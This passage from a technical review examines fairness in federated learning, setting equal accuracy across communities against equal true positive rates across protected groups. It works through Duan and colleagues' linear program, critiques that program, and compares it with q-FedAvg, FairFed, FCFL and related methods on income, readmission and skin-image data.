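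Equal accuracy also limits every community to the best accuracy achievable in the community that is hardest to predict. Suppose three clinics with 5,000, 4,000 and 1,000 patients could reach accuracies of 90%, 85% and 70%. Without any fairness condition, 8,600 of the 10,000 patients would get a correct decision. With equal accuracy, at most 7,000 would. The smallest clinic sets this limit, and it would set the same limit if it had only 100 patients. A tolerance of δ = 0.02 helps only a little, since the average of the three clinics' accuracies can then be at most 72%.

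### Equal inside each community but not overall

An invented network has two communities of 1,000 people each. Community 1 has 800 people from group A and 200 from group B, and half of each group is ill. Community 2 has 200 people from group A and 800 from group B, and a fifth of each group is ill. The shared classifier works differently in the two communities but treats the two groups alike within each community.

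| | Ill | Healthy | TPR | FPR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community 1, group A | 400 | 400 | 90% | 30% | 80% |
| Community 1, group B | 100 | 100 | 90% | 30% | 80% |
| Community 2, group A | 40 | 160 | 60% | 15% | 80% |
| Community 2, group B | 160 | 640 | 60% | 15% | 80% |

Accuracy is 80% in both communities, and for both groups within each community. A and B also have equal TPRs within each community. Across the network, however, the classifier flags 384 of the 440 ill members of A (87.3%) but only 186 of the 260 ill members of B (71.5%), so equal opportunity fails by nearly 16 points. This happens because most ill members of A live in Community 1, where the classifier finds 90% of ill people, while most ill members of B live in Community 2, where it finds 60%.

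Duan and colleagues give the general formula. Write w(A, c) for the share of A's ill members who live in community c, and w(B, c) for the same share in B. A group's overall TPR is the average of its TPRs in the communities, weighted by these shares. If both groups have the same TPR inside each community, t(c), then

overall TPR gap = sum over communities of (w(A, c) − w(B, c)) × t(c).

In the example, 90.9% of A's ill members and 38.5% of B's live in Community 1, a difference of 52.4 points. In Community 2, B's share is higher by the same amount. The gap is therefore 0.524 × 0.9 − 0.524 × 0.6, or 0.157.

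The gap vanishes if the ill members of both groups are spread across communities in the same proportions, or if the classifier detects the same share of ill people in every community. With three or more communities, the terms can also cancel by chance. Duan and colleagues doubt that the first condition often holds, because a history of segregation has tied race closely to neighbourhood. Clinics that each equalise TPRs among their own patients therefore cannot expect equal opportunity across the network.

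Equality across the network doesn't guarantee equality inside each institution either. *Demystifying Local and Global Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning* (Hamman and Dutta, 2023) illustrates both failures with two banks and a model that approves loans. The fairness criterion is equal approval rates for men and women. In one example, 90% of the customers at one bank are women and 90% at the other are men. The model rejects everybody at the first bank and approves everybody at the second, so each bank treats its men and women alike. But if the banks are the same size, the model approves 90% of men and 10% of women overall. In another example, both banks have the same mix of men and women, and the model approves only the men at one and only the women at the other. If the banks are the same size, the overall approval rates are equal, but each bank rejects everyone of one sex.

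Hamman and Dutta measure disparity by how much information a decision gives about a person's sex, and they split it into three parts:

- Unique disparity appears both inside institutions and in the network as a whole.
- Redundant disparity appears only in the network as a whole, and arises where sex and institution are correlated.
- Masked disparity appears only inside institutions, because it cancels out when somebody pools their records.

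The overall disparity is the unique part plus the redundant part, and the disparity inside institutions is the unique part plus the masked part. So if there is no disparity inside any institution, there is overall equality exactly when the redundant part is zero. The redundant part is zero whenever every institution has the same mix of men and women. The same split works for equal opportunity when applied only to people who are ill. In the two communities, the classifier's whole disparity is redundant, so neither clinic can see it in its own records.

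### The linear program

Duan and colleagues' method corrects the decisions of an already trained classifier. It builds on a procedure by Hardt and colleagues that randomly keeps or reverses each decision, with a probability that depends on the decision and the person's group. With two groups, there are four probabilities to choose, and they determine each group's new FPR and TPR.

For Community 1, keeping every decision gives an FPR of 30% and a TPR of 90%. Reversing every decision gives 70% and 10%. Flagging nobody gives 0% for both, and flagging everybody gives 100% for both. On a graph of TPR against FPR, these four points are the corners of a region, and randomly reversing decisions can reach every point in it and none outside. Hardt and colleagues find the best point with a linear program, in which the quantity to minimise and all the conditions are weighted sums of the unknowns. Computers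 can solve such problems exactly and quickly.

Duan and colleagues use four probabilities in every community, so a network of K communities has 4K unknowns. In a given cell, let TP, FN, FP and TN be the numbers of true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives under the original classifier. Let z₁ be the probability of keeping a yes and z₀ the probability of keeping a no. Then on average

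ill people flagged = z₁ × TP + (1 − z₀) × FN,

correct decisions = ill people flagged + z₀ × TN + (1 − z₁) × FP.

The program looks for the probabilities that minimise the number of wrong decisions in the whole network, under three sorts of condition.

- The ill people flagged in group A, added up over all communities and divided by the number of ill people in A, must equal the same ratio for B.
- Each community's error rate must equal the average of the communities' error rates.
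- Every probability must lie between 0 and 1.

The relaxed version applies the tolerance ε to the first condition and δ to the second.

The procedure has four steps.

1. The communities train a shared classifier with FedAvg.
2. Each community applies it to its own records and sends the server eight numbers, the shares of its records with each combination of decision, true label and group.
3. The server solves the linear program and sends each community its four probabilities.
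4. For each new person, the community draws a random number between 0 and 1. It keeps the classifier's decision if the number is no higher than the probability for that decision and group, and reverses it otherwise.

Nobody has to retrain the classifier. But the clinic must know each patient's protected attribute when it makes the decision, and two patients with identical records can get different answers.

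The paper gives two versions of the last step. The version above is its Algorithm 1, which is correct. The rule in its Proposition 3.2 swaps two cases, applying the probability for a no to people with a yes and vice versa. Where the program leaves the classifier unchanged, both probabilities are one, and the rule in Proposition 3.2 would then reverse every decision and turn an accuracy of 80% into 20%.

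The method extends to classifiers with more than two labels. The unknowns are the probabilities of changing each original label to each possible final label. For the skin-image data, which have seven diagnoses, two groups and five communities, there are 490 unknowns.

### What the program does to the two communities

Groups A and B have true positive rates of 87.3% and 71.5%, so to equalize them the program has to lower A's rate, raise B's, or do some of both. The resulting loss in accuracy depends on whose decisions the program reverses.

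| Reversing 100 decisions | Ill people among the 100 | Correct decisions lost |
|---|---|---|
| Community 1, yes to no | 75 | 50 |
| Community 1, no to yes | 12.5 | 75 |
| Community 2, yes to no | 50 | 0 |
| Community 2, no to yes | 10.5 | 79 |

In Community 2, half of the people whom the classifier flags are ill. Rejecting all of them corrects as many decisions as it makes wrong, so accuracy stays the same. The best solution makes three changes.

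- It reverses every yes for group A in Community 2. This affects 48 people, of whom 24 are ill, and lowers A's overall TPR from 87.3% to 81.8%.
- It reverses about 11% of the yes decisions for A in Community 1, or 52 people, of whom 39 are ill. This lowers A's TPR to 72.9% and costs 26 correct decisions.
- It reverses about 5.5% of the no decisions for B in Community 2. This flags 33 more people, of whom only three or four are ill, and also costs 26 correct decisions. B's TPR rises from 71.5% to 72.9%.

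The third change is needed for accuracy parity. Because Community 1 has lost 26 correct decisions, Community 2 has to lose 26 as well, and doing this by flagging more members of B at least narrows the TPR gap a little.

Both criteria now hold exactly. Accuracy is 77.4% in each community, and the overall TPR is 72.9% for each group. The classifier flags 510 of the 700 ill people in the network, down from 570. The table gives the result for each cell.

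| | TPR before | TPR after | FPR before | FPR after | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community 1, group A | 90% | 80.2% | 30% | 26.7% | 76.7% |
| Community 1, group B | 90% | 90% | 30% | 30% | 80% |
| Community 2, group A | 60% | 0% | 15% | 0% | 80% |
| Community 2, group B | 60% | 62.2% | 15% | 19.6% | 76.7% |

No member of group A in Community 2 can get follow-up care, however ill they are. Neither criterion detects this. Equal opportunity compares all ill members of A with all ill members of B, and the classifier identifies enough ill members of A in Community 1 to make up for those it misses in Community 2. Accuracy stays high because 160 of the 200 members of A in Community 2 are healthy, and the classifier is right about all of them. Comparing accuracy across all four combinations of group and community would not reveal the problem either, because this one is among the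 most accurate.

In Hamman and Dutta's terms, the program has replaced a redundant disparity with a masked one. The original classifier had equal TPRs for the two groups within each community but not overall. The corrected classifier has equal TPRs overall, but they differ by 62 points within Community 2.

Accuracy parity accounts for part of the loss in accuracy. The original classifier already satisfied it, with 80% accuracy in both communities. The most accurate way to reach equal opportunity alone averages 78.5%, with 77.0% in Community 1 and 80% in Community 2. Requiring equal accuracy as well lowers the average by about another point.

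Tolerances reduce the loss of accuracy further. With ε = 0.04 and δ = 0.02, average accuracy rises to 79.1%, less than a percentage point below the original. But the solution still rejects everyone in group A in Community 2, because this is the only change that doesn't lower accuracy.

### Requiring equal TPRs inside communities too

The obvious remedy is to require equal TPRs for A and B inside each community as well as overall. By the formula for the overall gap, two communities with different proportions of the groups' ill members can satisfy both only if they have the same TPR. All four cells must then share a single TPR, t. The best accuracy at each t is

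Community 1: 50% + t ÷ 3, for t up to 90%,

Community 2: 170% − 1.5 × t, for t from 60% upwards.

As t rises, accuracy rises in Community 1 and falls in Community 2. Accuracy is 71.8% in both at a TPR of 65.5%. The full set of conditions therefore lowers accuracy by 8.2 points, about three times as much as equal accuracy and overall equal opportunity alone. The drop is large because the classifier is much better at finding ill people in Community 1. Its TPR there has to fall by almost 25 points, and in Community 2 it has to flag many more healthy people to find a few more ill ones.

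An intermediate rule is much cheaper. One can limit the TPR gap inside each community instead of forcing it to zero.

| Largest TPR gap allowed inside a community | Accuracy in both communities | Overall TPR of both groups | TPR of group A in Community 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 77.4% | 72.9% | 0% |
| 20 points | 76.4% | 73.4% | 43.0% |
| 10 points | 75.1% | 71.4% | 54.1% |
| None allowed | 71.8% | 65.5% | 65.5% |

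Limiting the gap to 20 points lowers accuracy by one point and raises the TPR of the rejected cell from zero to 43%. Removing the last ten points of the gap lowers accuracy by more than three points. In this example, a loose limit prevents the worst outcome with little loss of accuracy, while exact equality inside communities requires a larger loss.

The 2024 program has no such condition. Duan, Xu and colleagues (2025) added one in *The Cost of Local and Global Fairness in Federated Learning*, where their program sets one tolerance for the TPR gap over the whole network and another for the gap inside each institution. That program drops equal accuracy across communities, so neither program covers all three conditions. The two would be easy to combine because all their conditions are linear.

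The later paper also measured how the two levels interact on real data. One model predicted whether people in the 50 American states had public health insurance, with white and non-white people as the groups. Before any correction, the TPR gap was 6.2 points nationally and averaged 10.3 points within states. Correcting only the national gap reduced it to 0.1 points but raised the average gap within states to 16.3. Correcting only the gaps within states lowered their average to 4.8 points and also reduced the national gap to 2.0. On the paper's other two datasets, where it used other fairness criteria, correcting the overall gap also reduced the gaps within institutions. The harmful exchange in the two-community example can therefore happen on real data, but it does not always happen.

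There are reasons to check fairness both within each clinic and across the whole network. A patient deals with one clinic and is affected by the model there, which is a reason to compare patients within that clinic. But a network that concentrates good service in places where few members of one group live treats that group worse overall, even if every clinic treats the groups equally. Duan and colleagues write that a hospital network has a legal duty to be fair to everyone it serves, but they cite a 2022 House bill that never became law.

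### How small can the loss be?

Duan and colleagues prove three theorems about their 2024 program. The first, Theorem 3.5, is that the program without tolerances always has a solution. They prove it with Farkas' lemma, a standard result about when linear equations have non-negative solutions. A shorter proof is to set every probability to one half. The corrected classifier then keeps or reverses each decision on the toss of a fair coin, and all the conditions hold.

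Theorem 3.6 is meant to show how accurate a classifier that meets both criteria can be. It states that its error rate cannot be lower than

(accuracy of the original classifier) − m × s ÷ σ²,

where m is the largest entry in the quantity that the program minimises and s is a number that summarises the program's conditions. The last symbol, σ, is the smallest singular value of the matrix that holds these conditions. A matrix with more columns than rows, like this one, has a smallest singular value of zero whenever one of its rows is a combination of the others.

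That is the case here. The program has one accuracy condition per community, which sets the difference between that community's error rate and the average to zero. These differences always add up to zero, so each condition follows from the others. With σ = 0, the formula divides by zero and the lower limit is minus infinity, so the theorem rules out no error rate.

Deleting the superfluous condition does not repair the proof. The proof uses the conditions to limit how large a solution can be, which works only if they determine all the unknowns. With two communities, the theorem's version of the program has 16 unknowns and at most ten independent equations, so many different solutions satisfy the equations and the proof would still have to divide by zero.

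There are two better ways to find a limit. One is to use the ceiling set by the worst-served community, which is simple and holds for every method. The other, for corrections of one particular classifier, is to solve the linear program, which gives the exact limit. In the example, random reversals cannot bring the error rate below 22.6% while meeting both criteria.

Hamman and Dutta calculate a different kind of limit by searching over every possible pattern of decisions, whether or not anyone could train a classifier to produce it. This limit is informative for equal approval rates, because even a perfect classifier violates that criterion when base rates differ. It would not help here, because a perfect classifier satisfies both accuracy parity and equal opportunity, so the limit would always be 100%. A useful limit has to reflect how well the available data separate ill people from healthy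 ones. Hamman and Dutta note that one can restrict their search to corrections of a trained classifier, which leads back to the region that Hardt and colleagues described.

Theorem 3.7 gives the minimum loss of accuracy as the difference between the error rates of the corrected and the original classifier. For the two communities this is 2.6 points, or about 52 more wrong decisions among 2,000. The theorem is correct for the method, but this loss is the minimum only among random reversals of one fixed set of decisions. Another classifier trained on the same data might meet both criteria with a much smaller loss of accuracy.

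Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, constructed a case where the difference is large. Half the people are positive. Group membership matches the true label 95% of the time, and a second feature, X, matches it 90% of the time. Because group membership is more reliable when the two features disagree, the most accurate classifier labels everyone in one group positive and everyone in the other negative. Its decisions don't distinguish between members of the same group, so adjusting them to equalize TPRs means labeling people positive at random, at the same rate in both groups, and accuracy falls to 50%. A classifier that used only X would be 90% accurate, with the same error rates in both groups.

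Woodworth and colleagues prove this for equalized odds, but the same reasoning applies to equal opportunity and to communities. If every community in a network had this same mix of people, Duan and colleagues' program would return an accuracy of 50%, although a classifier that used X would meet both criteria with 90% accuracy.

Woodworth and colleagues conclude that developers have to account for fairness during training. They propose training under an approximate fairness condition on one part of the data, then using the other part to correct any remaining gap through randomization.

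They also explain why a developer cannot guarantee exact equality from a sample. If one group has two positive people in the data and another has three, the first group's measured TPR can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and the second's 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. The two rates can match only at 0% or 100% unless some decisions are random. Random decisions can make them match in the sample, but new patients will differ from it. Duan and colleagues' program treats the shares that each community reports as exact. In the example, group A has 40 ill members in Community 2, so a measured TPR of 60% would have a standard error of nearly eight percentage points.

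### Using scores instead of decisions

Much of the avoidable loss arises because the linear program uses only the classifier's yes or no decisions and ignores the scores that most classifiers base them on. It withdraws 52 yes decisions from group A in Community 1 at random, so on average three quarters of the people who lose a yes are ill.

With scores, a clinic could withdraw the most doubtful yes decisions first. Suppose 80 of the 480 people flagged in that cell have scores close to the cut-off, and 48 of these 80 are ill. For every 100 decisions withdrawn from this group, the number of correct decisions falls by 20 instead of 50. If everything else stays the same, both criteria then hold at an accuracy of 78.6% instead of 77.4%, so the loss of accuracy is roughly half as large. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that working from a fixed set of decisions may limit accuracy, and they suggest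 using scores in later work.

Their 2025 paper starts from scores, but they add little to the program it solves in practice. The exact set of TPRs that a scoring model can reach is hard to compute when there are many labels, so the paper replaces it with a simpler shape. The corners of this shape are the TPRs of the ordinary classifier and of the rules that give everybody the same label. Each decision is then either the ordinary classifier's or a label drawn at random, much as in the 2024 program.

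Two other methods use the scores more fully. *LoGoFair* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives the most accurate classifier that meets group fairness limits both overall and inside each institution. No decision depends on a random draw. For equal opportunity, a person gets a yes if their score passes their group's cut-off. If the limit applies only to the network as a whole, that cut-off is the same in every institution. If there are also limits inside institutions, it can differ between them. The institutions find the cut-offs together, without sharing records.

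The method in *FedFACT* can also build the fairness limits into training, so the classifier does not need to know a person's group when it makes a decision. The best such classifier still uses group indirectly, by weighing how likely the person is to belong to each group given the rest of their data.

Neither method has a condition for equal accuracy across communities. Adding one looks feasible, because a community's accuracy, like a group's TPR, is a weighted sum of its members' chances of getting a yes, plus a constant.

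## What has enforcing one or both cost in experiments?

On three public datasets, Duan and colleagues lost between 1 and 16 percentage points of accuracy by requiring equal accuracy across communities and equal true positive rates (TPRs) across protected groups at once. When they made the communities more different from each other, the loss reached 35 points. Training methods for only one of the two criteria lost less accuracy, but on income data each roughly tripled the gap on the other criterion.

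### Giving badly served communities more weight

FedAvg minimises the average loss over all records. The method of Li and colleagues, q-FedAvg, instead minimises

sum over communities k of p(k) × F(k)^(q + 1) ÷ (q + 1).

Training weights each community in proportion to p(k) × F(k)^q, where F(k) is the loss in community k, p(k) is the community's usual weight and q is a number the developer chooses. With q = 0, this is ordinary training. With q = 4, a community with twice the loss of another counts 16 times as much per record. As q grows, the community with the highest loss increasingly dominates training.

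Each round of training has four steps.

1. The server sends the current model to a random selection of communities.
2. Each of them measures the model's loss on its own records and then trains the model further on them.
3. It multiplies the resulting change in the parameters by its loss to the power q and sends this to the server, along with a second number that helps to set the step size.
4. The server adds up the changes, divides by the sum of the second numbers and updates the model.

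The second number is there because a larger q makes the objective steeper, so a step size that works for one q may be too large for another. Li and colleagues derive a limit on the steepness, which lets a developer tune the step size once, at q = 0, and reuse it for other values of q.

They also prove that, if every community has the same usual weight, the losses vary no more between communities at q = 1 than at q = 0. The variance is the average of the squared losses minus the square of the average loss. Training with q = 1 minimizes the first term and training with q = 0 minimizes the second, so the variance cannot be larger at q = 1.

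This proof is about losses, and equal losses do not guarantee equal accuracy. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 58% for every patient at one clinic. Its accuracy there is 100%, and its average cross-entropy loss is 0.54. At another clinic, it gives the correct answer a probability of 90% for four fifths of patients and 10% for the rest. Its average loss is again 0.54, but its accuracy is 80%.

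In practice, the accuracies became more even. On data from a network of vehicle sensors, accuracy rose from 43.0% to 69.9% for the worst-served tenth of devices and fell from 95.7% to 94.0% for the best-served tenth, while the average barely changed. Across four datasets, the variance of accuracy fell by 45% on average, and average accuracy stayed about the same. On the Adult income data, Li and colleagues treated people with a PhD as one community and everyone else as another. Accuracy rose from 69.9% to 74.4% for PhDs and fell from 83.3% to 82.4% for the others, so the gap shrank from 13.4 points to 8.0, and overall accuracy fell by less than one point.

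### Weighting communities by their equal opportunity gap

*FairFed* (Ezzeldin, Yan and colleagues, 2021) also changes how much weight each community gets, but its goal is equal opportunity over the whole network.

1. Each community corrects its own training for bias between the protected groups. One way is to count records of rare combinations, such as women with high incomes, more heavily.
2. The server calculates the overall equal opportunity gap from encrypted sums, so it never sees any single community's figures.
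3. Each community works out how far its own gap is from the overall gap.
4. The server changes the communities' weights and averages their models.

The weights follow the formula

new weight = old weight − β × (distance − average distance),

where β controls how fast they can change. Suppose three clinics each have a weight of one third, the overall gap is eight points, and the clinics' own gaps are zero, seven and 14 points. Their distances are eight, one and six points, and the average is five. With β = 1, the weights become 30.3%, 37.3% and 32.3%. The clinic that already treats the groups equally loses the most weight, because the rule rewards a resemblance to the network as a whole.

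The rule therefore depends on communities correcting their own data. When only some of them did, FairFed needed at least 40% to do so before it beat plain averaging in which every community corrected its own data.

Ezzeldin and colleagues divided the Adult data among five artificial communities with very different shares of men and women. Their method, FairFed, cut the equal opportunity gap from 17.4 points to 1.7, while accuracy fell only from 83.5% to 83.0%. On the COMPAS data, with race as the protected attribute, the same version of the method cut the gap only from 6.5 points to 5.7.

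Their most realistic test used census records of 1.66 million people and treated each American state and Puerto Rico as a community. The gap between white and non-white people shrank only slightly, from 6.2 points to 5.0, and accuracy barely fell, from 80.0% to 79.9%.

### One aim at a time, and both together

On three datasets, Duan and colleagues compared both methods with their own, the linear program that randomly reverses some of a trained classifier's decisions.

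| | Income (Adult) | Hospital readmission | Skin images |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model predicts | Income above $50,000 | Readmission within 30 days | Which of seven diagnoses applies |
| Communities | People with and without a PhD | Seven sources of admission | Five age bands |
| Protected group | Women | African-American women over 60 | People over 60 |

For skin images, equal opportunity meant an equal true positive rate for one diagnosis, basal cell carcinoma. A gap in detecting melanoma, which is more dangerous, would not count as a violation.

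The experiments used 60% of each community's records for training, 20% to decide when to stop training, and the remaining 20% for testing. They compared all four methods on the income and skin-image data. All figures in the table are percentages or percentage points.

| | Average accuracy | Accuracy gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income: FedAvg | 85.4 | 12.4 | 10.6 |
| Income: q-FedAvg | 81.1 | 0.2 | 33.7 |
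| Income: FairFed | 84.6 | 36.2 | 1.7 |
| Income: linear program | 78.0 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Skin images: FedAvg | 76.9 | 31.1 | 9.2 |
| Skin images: q-FedAvg | 73.0 | 26.7 | 7.1 |
| Skin images: FairFed | 67.3 | 42.0 | 0.1 |
| Skin images: linear program | 62.3 | 8.9 | 1.2 |

On the income data, enforcing equal accuracy alone reduced performance by 4.3 points, equal opportunity alone by 0.8, and both together by 7.4. q-FedAvg widened the equal opportunity gap on the same data from 10.6 points to 33.7. Duan and colleagues write that it changed the gap little, which is true of the skin images.

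Training that protects communities does not always protect the demographic groups within them. *Minimax Demographic Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2022) compares doing as well as possible for the worst-served participant with doing so for the worst-served demographic group. It proves that the two aims are fully compatible if every group has a participant made up entirely of its members. Here, the PhD and non-PhD communities both include men and women, so this condition is not met.

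FairFed's accuracy gap of 36.2 points means that its model classified only 49% of PhDs correctly. A likely cause is that only about 600 of the 48,842 people in the Adult data have a PhD, so that community's starting weight is about 1%. The published formula sets no minimum weight, so a community whose gap is far from the overall gap could end up with a weight of zero or less unless the software prevents it. If that happened to PhDs, the model would learn nothing from their data, or even move away from fitting it.

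The small number of PhDs also limits what we can conclude about the accuracy gap. A fifth of the 600 PhDs is only 120 people, so their measured accuracy has a standard error of nearly four points. The difference between q-FedAvg's gap of 0.2 points and the linear program's 1.2 could easily be due to chance. Duan and colleagues' 95% interval for FedAvg's accuracy gap over five runs was 14 points plus or minus 11.

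The equal opportunity gap on skin images has the same weakness. Basal cell carcinoma accounts for about 500 of the 10,000 images, which leaves about 100 for testing, so a single image changes a group's true positive rate by a point or more.

### What the lost accuracy means

The comparison with q-FedAvg and FairFed appears to come from a single run, and the averages over five runs are less favourable to the linear program.

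| Average of five runs (%) | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Accuracy gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 85 | 75 | 14 → 3 | 10 → 2 |
| Hospital readmission | 83 | 82 | 9 → 3 | 7 → 2 |
| Skin images | 74 | 58 | 33 → 8 | 8 → 1 |

In these averages, performance drops by ten points on income data rather than 7.4, and by 16 points on skin images rather than 14.6. On readmission data it drops by one point, compared with 2.2 points in a separate set of results.

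A trained classifier is useful only if it does better than a simple rule that needs no training. On the Adult data, Duan and colleagues' adjusted classifier, averaged over five runs, does about as well by all three of their measures as a rule that predicts an income above $50,000 for everyone with a PhD and a lower income for everyone else. That rule is right about roughly 73% of PhDs and 77% of the others. It finds only about 4% of high earners, so the true positive rates for men and women are both close to zero. Predicting a low income for everybody would also be right about 76% of the time, since only about a quarter of the people in the data earn more than $50,000, but it would be unfair to PhDs, most of whom have high incomes.

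The adjusted classifier may still find many more high earners. Readers can't tell from the published results, which include the difference between the two TPRs but not the rates themselves.

The other datasets raise similar doubts. Ordinary moles make up about two thirds of the skin images, so a program that called every image a mole would be 67% accurate, compared with 58% after the adjustment. That program would have large accuracy gaps between age bands, since older people have more of the other conditions, but 58% is still a poor result for a diagnostic tool.

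In the full readmission dataset, about 11% of hospital stays led to readmission within 30 days. Always predicting no readmission would be right 89% of the time, compared with 83% for the unadjusted classifier. Unless Duan and colleagues changed the mix of records, we can learn little from the small drop in accuracy when fairness was enforced on this dataset, because the classifier had little accuracy to lose.

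Their method ran much faster than the others. On the income data, training with FedAvg took about three seconds, FairFed took five and a half minutes, and q-FedAvg took more than ten. On skin images, the times were about two minutes, three and a half minutes, and more than 36 minutes. Solving the linear program after training requires only one more exchange between the communities and the server. Li and colleagues found no significant slowdown at the values of q they recommend, so some of the difference may depend on the settings.

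### What a tolerance saves

Most of the loss comes from requiring communities to have exactly equal error rates. The table shows what Duan and colleagues found when they raised δ, the tolerance on those error rates, and kept the equal opportunity condition strict.

| | δ | Average accuracy | Accuracy gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0 | 78.0 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Income | 2 points | 80.4 | 5.3 | 0.8 |
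| Income | 4 points | 84.1 | 9.1 | 0.1 |
| Skin images | 0 | 62.3 | 8.9 | 1.2 |
| Skin images | 5 points | 68.7 | 17.6 | 1.0 |
| Skin images | 10 points | 73.6 | 24.2 | 3.4 |

With the loosest limit on the income data, accuracy was 84.1%, 1.3 points below the unadjusted classifier, and the equal opportunity gap was almost zero. Equal opportunity therefore lowered accuracy by at most 1.3 points, and equal accuracy caused nearly all the rest of the loss. But the loose limit narrowed the accuracy gap between communities only from 12.4 points to 9.1. On the readmission data, a tolerance of two points reduced the accuracy loss from 2.2 points to 0.2.

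On skin images, a gap of 8.9 points remained even with δ = 0. The program equalises accuracy exactly on the training records, but neural networks usually make fewer errors on images they have trained on than on new ones, and the size of that difference can vary between communities. Solving the program on records the network had not trained on, as Woodworth and colleagues recommend, would probably leave a smaller gap.

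With δ = 0 on the income data, loosening the equal opportunity limit to allow a TPR gap of four points lowered accuracy from 78.0% to 75.8% and raised the program's predicted loss from 7.4 points to 9.6. For a single classifier and set of records, loosening a limit cannot raise the predicted loss, because the stricter solution is still allowed. The rows must come from different trained classifiers or different divisions of the data, so differences of about two points between them mean little.

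### Communities that differ more

Duan and colleagues also built artificial communities from the income and skin-image data to see how the cost depends on differences between communities. In one setting, every community had the same mix of people. In another, they separated the protected group from everyone else as far as possible. In a third, they spread both the protected attribute and the true labels unevenly across communities.

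| | Accuracy gap before | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, same mix | 1.7 | 81.7 | 79.9 | 1.8 |
| Income, both uneven | 7.0 | 87.5 | 83.7 | 3.8 |
| Income, sexes separated | 14.5 | 85.5 | 74.5 | 11.0 |
| Skin images, same mix | 3.4 | 69.5 | 68.8 | 0.7 |
| Skin images, both uneven | 45.1 | 68.1 | 50.9 | 17.2 |
| Skin images, age groups separated | 66.2 | 67.5 | 33.0 | 34.5 |

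The loss grows with the gap in the original classifier's accuracy between communities. In the worst case, the five communities started with accuracies of 87%, 93%, 64%, 45% and 27%, and the program brought all of them to between 32% and 35%.

Duan and colleagues conclude from the income data that more accuracy is lost when communities differ more. The loss is 0.018 when communities have the same mix of sexes, according to their table, and 0.110 when the sexes are separated. Their text gives 0.108 for the same mix, which would leave almost no increase, but this is presumably a slip because 0.018 is the difference between the two accuracies.

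Separating the sexes makes each community largely one sex, so equal accuracy and equal opportunity apply to nearly the same groups. This removes the freedom that comes from sorting people in two different ways. The original skin-image communities have a similar overlap with the protected group, people over 60. Two of the five communities are people aged 60 to 70 and people over 70, though the over-70 community also includes patients of unknown age. The test is therefore a poor model of a city where people of each race live in many neighbourhoods.

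The loss of accuracy also depends on which classifier the program starts from. With the sexes separated, Duan and colleagues varied two training settings, the number of passes through the local records and the number of records in each update. Two of the resulting classifiers were almost equally accurate, at 86.3% and 85.5%. The adjustment lowered the first to 66.8% and the second to 75.9%. Across six settings, the loss ranged from 9.6 to 19.5 percentage points. The adjustment closed both gaps every time, but a developer who tried several classifiers could have halved the loss.

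### Other methods that pursue both aims

Duan and colleagues say they found no earlier work that tried to achieve both kinds of fairness in federated learning, so they compared their method only with methods that pursue one. But at least three earlier papers had pursued some version of both.

*Addressing Algorithmic Disparity and Performance Inconsistency in Federated Learning* (Cui, Pan and colleagues, 2021) introduced FCFL, a method with two training stages. It limits the disparity between protected groups inside each institution and, within those limits, performs as well as possible for the worst-served institution.

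1. The server lowers the loss of the worst-served institution. Whenever a disparity exceeds its limit, the next update reduces the excess, provided that the worst loss does not rise.
2. The server then lowers the average loss, accepting only updates that raise no institution's loss and keep every disparity within its limit.

The second stage matters because a model that is best for the worst-served institution may be needlessly bad for the others. The first stage can always begin from a model that gives everyone the same answer, which has no disparity.

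Cui and colleagues tested equal opportunity by race on the Adult data, with the same PhD and non-PhD communities. The true positive rates of the racial groups originally differed by 10.5 points among PhDs and 18.3 among non-PhDs. When this gap was limited to five points in each community, accuracy fell by three points for PhDs and two for non-PhDs.

Cui and colleagues also used records from 11 real hospitals to predict which patients would stay in intensive care for more than a week. Here the fairness criterion was an equal share of positive predictions for each race. With a limit of five points, FCFL reduced the largest gap in any hospital to 6.8 points, which missed the target but was closer than the 11 or 12 points of three other methods. Accuracy at the worst-served hospital was 60.9%, compared with 60.5% with no fairness limit, so the limit caused no measurable loss of accuracy. These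 hospitals are more like the communities in the theory than PhD holders are.

FCFL does not quite contradict Duan and colleagues, because it helps the worst-served institution without making accuracies equal, and it controls true positive rates within each institution rather than across the network. Cui and colleagues say that it cannot guarantee reasonable fairness overall.

FairFed comes closer to a counterexample. In an appendix to the paper that Duan and colleagues used as a baseline, Ezzeldin and colleagues add accuracy to the rule for the weights. Each community's distance becomes

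η × (distance from the overall equal opportunity gap) + (1 − η) × (distance from the overall accuracy).

The experiments measured both the equal opportunity gap and the unevenness of accuracy, taken as the standard deviation of the communities' accuracies. In the most uneven version of the Adult data, setting η = 0.2 reduced the standard deviation from 8.2 points under FedAvg to 6.2 and the equal opportunity gap from 17.4 points to 5.8. Accuracy fell from 83.5% to 82.9%. Without the accuracy term, the standard deviation was 6.4 points and the equal opportunity gap was only 1.7, so adding the term reduced the standard deviation by just 0.2 points and widened the gap.

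On the COMPAS data, FairFed reduced the standard deviation of accuracy across communities from 5.3 points to 4.9 but widened the equal opportunity gap from 6.5 points to 8.5. Ezzeldin and colleagues write that it improved both measures on both datasets, but that is not true in this setting. The small fall in standard deviation is understandable, because FairFed takes weight away from any community whose accuracy is far from the average, including the worst-served one, whereas q-FedAvg gives that community more weight.

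The third method, mFairFL, comes from *Multi-dimensional Fair Federated Learning* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2023). It aims for similar accuracy for every participant and fairness between groups over the whole network. Each participant's loss includes a penalty for disparity between groups, which grows while the disparity exceeds a tolerance. The server then compares the directions of the participants' parameter updates. If two directions conflict, it adjusts one towards the other before averaging. It orders these adjustments so that the final model conflicts least with the worst-served participants.

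Su and colleagues measured equalized odds instead of equal opportunity. The last two columns of the table show their scores on the Adult data. A score of zero is perfect.

| | Accuracy | Equalized odds violation | Unevenness between participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedMGDA+ (participants only) | 83.7% | 0.237 | 0.063 |
| FairFed (groups only) | 75.6% | 0.004 | 0.244 |
| mFairFL (both) | 79.2% | 0.003 | 0.036 |

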